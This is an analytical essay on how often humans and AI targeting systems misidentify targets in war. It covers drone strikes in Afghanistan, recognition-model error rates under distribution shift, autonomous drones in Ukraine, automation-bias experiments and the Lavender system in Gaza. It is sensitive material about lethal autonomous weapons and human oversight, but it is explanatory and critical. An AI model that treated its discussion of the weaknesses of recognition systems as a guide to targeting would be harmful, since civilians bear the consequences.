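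According to Hathaway and Khan, the people watching took a series of ordinary actions as evidence of a plot. Someone loaded a package "gingerly" into the car. The car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, and someone opened a gate for it and shut it again. Watching for longer only gave the crew more to misread. A drone strike killed the driver and nine other civilians, seven of them children, when he pulled in at his family's home. The Air Force general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports an existing belief. He also found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed, as Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*.

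In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. The platoon was twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, had taken casualties, and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gunners confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. His men hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

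All the sources had agreed, but they may not have been independent. People who expect the enemy at any moment are more likely to mistake a moving shape for the enemy, and a second observer with the same expectation adds little evidence.

Ramos concludes that a person should still make the decision to kill in close ground combat. He thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have prevented his mistake, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But on a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he doubts that any amount of data would let a machine tell which. His story can't establish this, because it shows an experienced officer with good information making a mistake, and the case for leaving the decision to people like him depends on machines doing worse.

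### Arkin, Heller and the soldiers who held their fire

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who drew on the Army survey, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until a target is confirmed, or even until the other side shoots first. Anger and panic cannot affect its decisions, and it can combine more sensor data than a person can, and do so faster. It also need not discard information that contradicts expectations, the way the crew of the Vincennes did.

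Heller adds that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who doesn't exist. Human Rights Watch imagined a soldier who meets children playing with toy guns, sees the fear on their mother's face and understands that nobody is attacking. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a friend die, and the children are fifteen. This soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger and shoot. Heller thinks training is unlikely to solve this. In a simulation of air defence at sea, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

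Heller is right about the idealised soldier, but he compares a tired recruit with a future machine, whose superiority he calls only a matter of time. Most of his evidence also concerns people who had to decide quickly and alone, so it applies much better to a soldier at a checkpoint than to a targeting team with a day to check its information.

Arkin's point about self-preservation is stronger. The Joint Staff paper notes that misidentification in Afghanistan often happened when troops fired in self-defence at people who seemed hostile. If no soldier is in danger, there is less reason to shoot at someone who only might be hostile. But a remotely piloted drone also keeps soldiers out of range, and a human still decides whether to fire.

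CNA cites a study in which the rate of civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan was ten times as high for drone strikes as for strikes by crewed aircraft. It blames complicated chains of command and information that did not reach the people who needed it, and says that faith in the drone's precision had led forces to adopt poor procedures. The finding applies only to the period studied, and the two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions, so it isn't an error rate for drone crews. It does suggest that keeping crews physically safe is not enough to ensure they make good decisions.

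An attack in Uruzgan in February 2010 illustrates both the problem and the best reply to Heller. A Predator crew followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the same video told the crew that children were present, but the crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground, and its own descriptions made the group sound more threatening. Helicopters attacked, but the pilots stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which women in Afghanistan typically wear. The pilots reported that they might have hit civilians. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties, and would probably have caused more if the pilots had kept firing.

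Lewis and Ilachinski give examples of troops who held back in time to avoid a mistaken attack. A soldier at a checkpoint fired a warning flare at an approaching car, which kept coming. He noticed the haze and decided he had time to fire a second flare, after which the driver stopped. A helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road, as people planting bombs do, flew round for another look, and saw that they were children. Such decisions rarely enter statistics because nobody investigates an attack that did not happen, so casualty records make human judgment look worse than it is.

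People can also learn from mistakes, as the changes in Afghanistan showed, but armies learn slowly. The Joint Staff paper found that lessons from checkpoints in Iraq had apparently not reached Afghanistan, and that lessons about airstrikes in Afghanistan had not reached the NATO forces bombing Libya.

### Where the errors go when the operator leaves

Fully autonomous targeting would remove some of these errors, such as an operator's hand slipping after a sleepless night, or a frightened operator mistaking a climbing aircraft for a diving one. If the Rangers in Khowst had carried reliable position trackers, a weapon that checked them might not have fired on their position.

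Other errors would still occur, but the people who plan the operation and write the program would make them. Heller himself insists that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide to kill, because it follows targeting rules that people gave it. In Kabul, the fatal assumption was that a particular kind of car, behaving in a particular way, belonged to a bomber. A planner could have put the same assumption into a weapon's target description, and the weapon would then have identified many white Corollas as targets, even without confirmation bias. In Kunar, a better camera might have distinguished a sickle from a rifle, but a rule that treated digging near an old firing position as hostile would still have made the girls targets.

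CNA's account of one Patriot shootdown in 2003 lists several causes: the operator's failure to check the available information, the decision to place the battery where it was, the lack of agreed corridors for returning aircraft, and training that had not taught crews to compare their data with other sources. Removing the operator would not have corrected the planning decisions.

Moving decisions to planners can still reduce harm. Planners are usually rested and safe, and can take advice. CNA credits much of the progress in Afghanistan to preparation that left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under fire. But one bad target description affects every engagement that relies on it. In Afghanistan, even after careful planning, a person could still notice brightly coloured clothes and stop the attack.

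## How often machines choose the wrong target

A machine's accuracy is easier to test than a soldier's because engineers can run a recognition system on thousands of images whose contents they already know and count its mistakes. Researchers have published many such counts for military vehicles, drones and people. But the results vary widely with the test conditions, and nearly all of them measure whether the system recognized the kind of object in the image, which is only part of choosing the right target.

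### From sensor to label

A recognition system starts with data from a sensor, such as a camera, thermal camera or radar. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes two further stages for radar images. Detection searches a large image for regions that might contain a target, and classification assigns each region to a category. The classifier, usually a neural network, computes a score for every category and typically converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100%. The category with the highest percentage becomes the label, and that percentage is the confidence score.

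Some errors begin with the sensor. A heat camera barely registers a target that is as warm as its surroundings. Other errors begin with missing information. When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, either the jet's identification transponder or the battery's ability to receive its signal had failed, according to Brookings. The crew also knew less than usual about the aircraft around them because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

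At the detection stage, the system can miss a small or distant object, or raise a false alarm over something in the background. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists cloud edges and waves among the causes of false alarms in infrared images. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a thermal-image drone detector performed worst in urban scenes and against buildings, partly because it mistook aircraft for drones.

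Classification can go wrong because many classifiers have no category for "unknown". In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images. For ten of the types, the training images came only from a different viewing angle than the test images. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks identified these vehicles correctly only 9% of the time. They labeled about 90% of the test images of these vehicles as one of the other 30 types, which they had seen from the test angle in training. They were right 69% of the time on those 30 types, so a user might have thought the system was working reasonably well.

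Shaya suggests that the system refer an image to an analyst whenever its training images of a candidate vehicle were all taken from angles very different from that of the new image. This is simple to check because a radar's viewing angle is always known. A fully autonomous weapon has no analyst, so it would have to hold fire in these cases, which would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

Another problem is that the rule for setting a firing threshold works only if the confidence score is a reliable probability, and often it isn't. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (2023) describes a real search for a missing person in which two detectors examined 18,759 images. One flagged 1,522 images at a threshold of 50% confidence, and the other flagged 1,377 at 60%. If the scores had been reliable probabilities, at least half of the flagged images would have shown a person.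 Reviewers checked all of them by hand and passed four on to the search teams. Some of the rest may have shown searchers, but the detectors frequently labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

### Recognising a tank and recognising a civilian

A good image can usually show whether an object is a tank, which does not depend on who is driving it. Whether a person may be attacked, however, depends on their status, such as being a fighter, a civilian, wounded or surrendering. Two people can look the same but differ in status, and a soldier's status changes when they surrender. Fighters may also conceal their status. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) mentions going without a uniform, hiding weapons and travelling with a child as ways to do this.

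Developers have tended to classify people by something visible rather than by their actual status as combatants or civilians. In *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016), a network labelled anyone holding a gun a "probable terrorist" and anyone without one a civilian. Even if it recognised guns perfectly, the network would label a police officer holding a gun as a probable terrorist and a fighter who has put down his rifle to eat as a civilian.

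More recent work has a similar gap. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026), Shuvo, Panth and colleagues trained a detector on seven categories, including "soldier" but not "civilian", so their results can't show how often it would mistake a civilian for a soldier. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes teaching a network to tell combatants from non-combatants using videos from the internet, but says only that such a dataset "could be built up".

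There appear to be no published error rates for judging status, so for weapons that attack people, f is unknown for the mistakes that matter most. The gap matters less when identifying an object largely establishes its status, as with an incoming missile, than it does for trucks. A classifier can correctly recognise an army truck without detecting that a farmer now owns it.

### What the published rates mean

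Even papers on object detection rarely report the false-alarm rate f. A detector can raise a false alarm anywhere in an image, so there is no natural count of the non-targets it correctly ignored. Researchers usually report precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real targets that the detector finds (1 − m).

Shuvo and colleagues tested a small detector on drone images altered to imitate heat cameras, night vision and light fog. Depending on the version, 25% to 38% of its alarms were wrong (precision of 62% to 75%), and it missed 33% to 44% of the targets (recall of 56% to 67%). The network was designed to run quickly on cheap hardware, so larger ones may do better.

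These precision figures would not hold on a battlefield where targets are more or less common than in the test images. For example, precision measured on images full of tanks is a poor predictor of precision on a road full of family cars.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested freely available detectors on military footage from France and Norway that included snow, rain and objects partly hidden by trees. The footage was not public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. The best detector reached an average precision of about 29%. This measure combines precision and recall across all thresholds, and a perfect detector would score 100%. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector scored above 10% for small objects seen from the air.

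This does not mean that 71% of the best detector's alarms were wrong, because average precision also falls when a detector draws its box in slightly the wrong place, for example by leaving out a tank's gun barrel. None of the detectors had been trained on this kind of military footage, and the study concludes that such training is still crucial. An army's own system could do much better. But the test was easier than a weapon's task in one respect, because it put military and civilian vehicles in a single category. The study notes that a human operator would still have to judge the threat.

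### New places, bad weather and unfamiliar angles

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a large collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types, shows how much this can reduce accuracy. The best network identified about 96% of the vehicles correctly when training and test images came from similar conditions. Networks trained on images from open ground identified between 13% and 34% correctly when tested on images from a city, a factory or a wood.

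Shaya investigated why. Given only the background, a network still identified 63% of the vehicles in familiar scenes, compared with 2.5% by guessing. It had learned which surroundings went with which vehicle. In new scenes, these associations caused errors, and hiding the background raised accuracy from 23% to 31%. The same shortcut works on MSTAR, a dataset researchers have used for over 25 years, which contains radar images of ten military vehicles. Networks score about 99% on it, and still score 73% with the vehicles removed.

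Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training. It averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Training on more angles did not help if the total number of images stayed the same.

None of these figures is a false-alarm rate. The tests count confusing two models of van as a mistake, but that mistake would not matter for a weapon that attacks only tanks. The figures do show that a network's high score in one place is weak evidence of how well it will do in another, and that a network can score well by relying on something other than the target.

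Bad weather can also make a model less accurate. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO added artificial rain, snow and other obstructions to photographs of 18 kinds of military vehicle (*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, 2025). One model correctly identified the vehicle in about 81% of the clear photographs. Its accuracy fell by 60 percentage points when streaks of rain covered about 80% of the image, but by only 22 when six thick bars covered the same share, presumably because the bars left larger pieces of the vehicle visible.

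More training did not necessarily solve this. Adapting another model to the 18 vehicles by training only its final layer raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 56% to 88%. But the adapted model lost a larger share of its accuracy in snow. Calculated from the published scores, its average accuracy across all levels of snow rose only from 30% to about 32%, so testing it only in clear weather would have greatly overstated the improvement in snow. Larger models performed better, though they also lost accuracy.

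*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) found that the heaviest simulated fog reduced a drone detector's score by 96%, and that most of the loss had already occurred in light to moderate fog. The detector mainly stopped finding drones or became less confident about them. A weapon with this problem would fail to detect targets, which may be harmless. A classifier that mislabels unfamiliar vehicles as types it knows is more dangerous, because the weapon keeps firing. Drift can therefore make a weapon either safer or deadlier for civilians, and a fall in accuracy isn't enough to tell which.

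Most of these experiments simulated bad conditions, but Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used 289 real images of military vehicles from three videos from Ukraine. The model that van Woerden and colleagues had tested in artificial rain was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. Alblas and colleagues attribute the differences to video quality. Three videos are far too few to estimate an average, and the results varied so much that an average would be a poor guide for the commander of any one operation.

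The best-known military example is Project Maven, an American system that began by searching drone footage for objects of interest. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that, a week into its combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy. According to ARI, an American AI policy group, the training images initially came only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the software was little use for monitoring refugee movements there, and its developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. Press reports in 2024 compared Maven with human analysts, and The Kyiv Independent summarised the results as mixed. Those reports describe older software, so they don't establish Maven's error rate today.

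The episode also shows that new training data can correct errors caused by distribution shift once somebody notices them. Maven's users could see that its output was poor, but users of a weapon that attacks without sending back video have much less chance to notice errors.

### Proving that errors are rare

Suppose a weapon has made no mistakes in testing. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence is therefore the solution of

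$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

which is approximately 3/n. After 300 trials without an error, the rate could still be about 1%. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and a single error raises that number to about 4,700.

Testers also need trials on objects that are not targets. Correctly recognising 3,000 tanks puts an upper bound on the miss rate, but bounding the false-alarm rate as tightly requires 3,000 buses, tractors and ambulances. Where lawful targets are very rare, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate is too high. To show that a new system would wrongly shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,000 flights, roughly the Patriots' rate in Iraq, testers would need about 60,000 independent flights without a mistake.

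Independent test images are difficult to obtain. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the videos in a standard American set of infrared images of military vehicles have similar backgrounds and nearly identical successive frames. Three hundred frames from ten such videos may amount to little more than ten independent trials, and ten trials without an error are still consistent with an error rate of 26%. Shaya similarly warns that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. *ATRNet-STAR* divides its images at random for the test in familiar conditions, so its 96% may be too high even for those conditions.

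The bound applies only to conditions like those of the test. A system might pass 3,000 trials in summer and still fail in snow. Alblas and colleagues point out that nobody can test every possible image, because the range is essentially unlimited. Commanders can narrow the range by restricting where and when they use a weapon. But retraining a system for new conditions produces a new network, so strictly speaking the testers have to start counting trials again.

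### The test near Bakhmut

There is very little evidence from fully autonomous attacks. In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test from two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that ten small drones flew to the front line near Bakhmut with no video link or other connection to their operators. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots later inspected the area with other drones and concluded that the hits included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

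Kokhanovskyy sells drones and is the only source for this account. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. Even if the account is accurate, nobody has published what the ten drones detected, what they ignored or what happened to those that hit nothing. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that when drones fly without a link, nobody can verify what they detected, even after the strike.

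The account mentions no false alarms, but this does not show that the drones could tell soldiers from civilians. If they attacked everything they recognised, they did not need to make that distinction, because the operators had in effect assumed that anyone in the area was a lawful target. Under such a rule, f for civilians is the probability that the drone recognises a person, so a better detector would kill more of the civilians in the area. Only the choice of area protects them. That may be adequate on a stretch of front line that all civilians have left, but the harm depends on how well the operators know who is still there.

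### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators had sent the drone to that station, where software that could reportedly recognise propane tanks was to pick the final target. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target.

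The evidence that the drones were autonomous is fairly strong, but it comes mostly from Ukrainian officials and from experts who examined wreckage, and so largely from one side in the war. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. The officials said that an unencrypted computer on board held images of the terrain and code showing what the drone was to attack. They showed reporters the wreckage of two such drones, but the newspaper's article does not include wreckage from the one that killed the three civilians.

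The known failure was in navigation, and a perfect classifier would not have prevented it. There is no evidence that the software mistook the victims for propane tanks. The formula for expected harm assumes that a weapon reaches whatever it attacks, so a full count would add the harm from weapons that land elsewhere. People had also chosen to attack a petrol station in a city. If the drone had reached the propane tanks as intended, the explosion might well have killed bystanders too.

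It is also debatable whether the drone's targeting was fully autonomous. The answer depends on whether the target was the station, which people selected much as they select a cruise missile's target, or a particular tank, which the software selected. In either case, nobody could call off the attack once the drone was on its way. An operator with a video link might have steered it round the building or away from the people nearby.

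We can't calculate an error rate from the Bakhmut or Zaporizhzhia cases. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, but there is no public count of how many flew or what they hit.

### Why a hit rate is not a false-alarm rate

Self-guiding drones plausibly hit far more often than manually flown ones, as their supporters often argue. Jamming or a hill can cut the video link in the last seconds of a flight, when a pilot needs it most, while software on board can keep the drone on course. But the hit rate measures only how often a drone reaches its target, whether or not the target was the right one. Meduza notes that until now, drones have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on after an operator has chosen the target. Any mistake in choosing the target in those attacks was therefore the operator's.

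In an invented example, pilots choose the wrong vehicle 5% of the time, manually flown drones hit 20% of the chosen vehicles, and self-guiding drones hit 70%. On average, 100 manually flown drones would hit 19 lawful targets and one wrong vehicle, while 100 self-guiding drones would hit 66.5 lawful targets and 3.5 wrong vehicles. The higher hit rate makes the pilots' mistakes more deadly because fewer of the wrongly chosen vehicles escape.

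However, an army that wants to destroy a fixed number of targets needs fewer drones if they hit more often. It would have to send 350 manually flown drones to match the 100 self-guiding ones. Both groups would hit the same number of wrong vehicles, but 280 of the manually flown drones would miss and come down somewhere else, compared with 30 of the self-guiding ones. In a town, fewer misses could make civilians safer.

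This advantage comes from better steering, so an army can have it while a person still chooses every target. If the software also chooses the targets, its hit rate is even less informative about false alarms, because a drone that attacked every person it saw, civilians included, could still have a perfect hit rate.

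## What a human supervisor catches and misses

Suppose a machine misjudges 5% of the objects it examines, and a person reviews every judgment. After the review, 1% of the judgments are still wrong if the person misses a fifth of the machine's errors, and 4% if the person misses four fifths. These numbers are illustrative, but even equally skilled people could plausibly differ this much. The one who misses more may be looking at the same blurry image that misled the machine.

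The general rule is

$$P(\text{both err}) = P(\text{machine errs}) \times P(\text{person errs} \mid \text{machine has erred})$$

If the machine misjudges 5% of objects and the supervisor misjudges 20%, only 1% get past both as errors if their mistakes are independent, so that the supervisor is no more likely to err where the machine has erred. If the supervisor misjudges every object that the machine misjudges, all 5% get through, although the supervisor's overall error rate is still 20%. In the formula for expected harm, v is the share of the machine's false alarms that the supervisor catches. It is 80% for a supervisor who overlooks a fifth of them and 20% for one who overlooks four fifths.

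A supervisor and a machine can make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence or the same assumption, such as that anyone digging beside a road is planting a bomb. Even a supervisor with separate evidence may defer to the machine's answer after seeing it first. A second camera would help if the image were poor, but it wouldn't correct a bad assumption or keep the supervisor from deferring.

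### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when an operator approves a strike on a bus that the software labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a radar operator ignores an approaching missile because no alarm has sounded.

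Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. For a supervisor who reviews only the machine's alarms, automation bias lowers v, the share of false alarms rejected, and aversion raises w, the share of lawful targets wrongly rejected. Aversion can also kill civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, count the Vincennes shootdown as an example because the crew disregarded correct data from the Aegis system.

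A supervisor can miss a larger share of a machine's errors when the machine becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In an invented example, a new version of a machine errs in 2% of cases, down from 5%, but its supervisor now overlooks 60% of the errors instead of 20%. The share of judgments still wrong after supervision rises from 1% to 1.2%.

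Such trust is reasonable when false alarms are rare. In the earlier illustrative case with 90% lawful targets, only five of the machine's 860 alarms are false, so someone who has just approved a hundred correct alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too. Attention also tends to wane during long, uneventful watches, which is a particular problem for veto arrangements because the weapon fires if the operator does nothing.

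### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The most relevant experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets enrolled in a compulsory course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. The civilians came from a 2022 survey. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

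Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did five easier and five harder test rounds, with either ten or seven seconds per aircraft. The easier rounds showed enough of the aircraft to determine the answer, while the harder ones hid one feature completely.

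In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received advice, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. Whether the advice was right also varied at random. In the remaining rounds, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

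In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for civilians. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4% of these rounds and civilians in 45.1%.

All four percentages are shares of every easier round with AI advice (516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians), including rounds where the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. In a separate analysis limited to 870 rounds with wrong advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes towards AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

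The 44% and 45% figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If about half of the advice was right, as the random design suggests, participants "rejected" correct advice in about 90% of the rounds where they received it. That is hard to believe unless the count includes everyone who kept their first answer, even when it was right and the AI agreed. These figures are therefore poor evidence of distrust. According to the study, its measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

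The same method of counting probably makes participants look better when the advice was wrong. Someone who had already misidentified the aircraft and then got the same wrong answer from the AI had no reason to switch, and apparently counted as having rejected the advice. This may have happened often, because the civilians got only 52% of their practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%. These results don't show that cadets would catch 92% of a machine's false alarms, because a supervisor who independently makes the same mistake as the machine also lets the false alarm through.

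Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes the use of AI, may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. That is plausible, but the study's design cannot establish it, because the cadets were volunteers from a highly selective academy and took the survey three years after the civilians, with ChatGPT released in between. Cadets also changed their answers in only 14% of the rounds with advice, compared with 23% for civilians, so stubbornness may account for some of the difference. It does not explain all of it, because cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

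The experiment could not measure errors of omission, since participants never had to act without a prompt. It took a median of 12 minutes, too short to show what happens to attention in the sixth hour of a watch. Nobody was tired, afraid or responsible for a real aircraft. Participants also always gave an answer before they saw the advice, which may have reduced the bias that operators show when the machine's label is already on the screen.

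### Does knowing about AI help?

The civilians were a subset of the 9,000 adults who did the same task in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Across the whole group, people who knew least about AI changed their answer on an AI's advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that greater knowledge makes them more careful.

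But half of the advice was right, and switching to follow right advice is not automation bias. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that experts resisted bad advice, or that they ignored good advice too. The statistical models also explained very little of the variation between answers. In the later comparison with the cadets, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. Teaching operators about AI may still help, but these results only weakly support relying on such training.

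People may not accurately report how they use advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often said they distrusted the AI. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and none described following the AI blindly. But experiments that record what people do when a machine contradicts them give a different impression.

### A robot that gave random advice

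Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to imagine operating an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

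The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was random. Even so, when it disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and the 423 participants in a second experiment, held online, did so 67.3% of the time. Participants changed their decisions about whether to fire about as often.

The reversals made participants much less accurate. In the first experiment, 72.1% of their initial answers were right, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. This could happen because most initial answers were right and there were only two options, so a robot that disagreed with a right answer had to be wrong.

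Participants also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random and therefore no evidence that they were right. In a targeting team, that extra confidence could discourage people from rechecking the target.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than its image on a screen, and participants deferred to the machine 65% of the time even when its advice appeared only in a text box. They were somewhat more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is safer than the opposite bias.

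These rates are far above the 8% and 18% in the aircraft study, but the figures are not directly comparable. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed, while the aircraft study's figures include people who already shared the AI's mistake. The tasks also differed. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide, whereas in the drone task they had only a shaky memory of a symbol they could no longer see. People who doubted themselves were more likely to give in. The experiments therefore suggest that supervisors can resist bad advice much better when they have something to check it against.

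The drone task does not resemble real targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues emphasise, and the participants were not soldiers. They never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Many supervisors of real strikes may also lack this feedback, because it can take months to establish who died.

### When adding a person makes decisions worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 non-military experiments on people working with AI. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation so that results from tests with different scales can be compared. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever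 was better (g = −0.23).

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people advised by the AI with 69%. In the same set-up with photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

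In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which their earlier study had hardly covered. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human audits were small.

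This suggests that human approval of targets will help least where machines have become better than people, which may happen first in tasks such as telling one vehicle from another in a clear image. It should help most where people are still better, perhaps in recognising that someone is trying to surrender. But no meta-analysis can establish whether people or machines are better at either task in a war.

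These studies also measure accuracy, speed or quality rather than harm, so a supervisor who lowers accuracy might still reduce harm by preventing the worst errors. Most of the experiments let people overrule the AI in either direction. A supervisor who can only veto strikes cannot turn a correct "hold fire" into a strike, and so has one fewer way to make the outcome worse.

### What happened with Lavender

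The best-known dispute about human approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. According to The Washington Post, someone's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changed phone numbers.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an account by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on anonymous intelligence sources. As excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), it reported that early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt the Lavender software's lists. One source described the people involved as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. They reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

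Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports, citing anonymous sources, that the intelligence unit that built Lavender itself determined that the system was 90% accurate. Nobody has published how the unit did so. A 10% error rate across a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people were wrongly included, but the sources do not establish that the rate applied to the whole list or that the military attacked everyone on it.

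If the reported check took place as described, its main defect was what the analyst looked for, rather than the 20 seconds it took. Checking whether a target is male can catch a woman whom the software has flagged by mistake, but v is zero for a man whom the software has mistaken for a militant, however long the analyst looks.

The Israeli military rejected the account. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", in a statement quoted in *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024). The Israeli legal scholars Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan also described such tools as only a preliminary step before officers and lawyers examine each target.

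Kahn and colleagues go further and think the first reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which only partly supports them. The Post reported that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, which contradicts the claim that 20 seconds was the general practice. It also reported that the military had cut the number of human-derived sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

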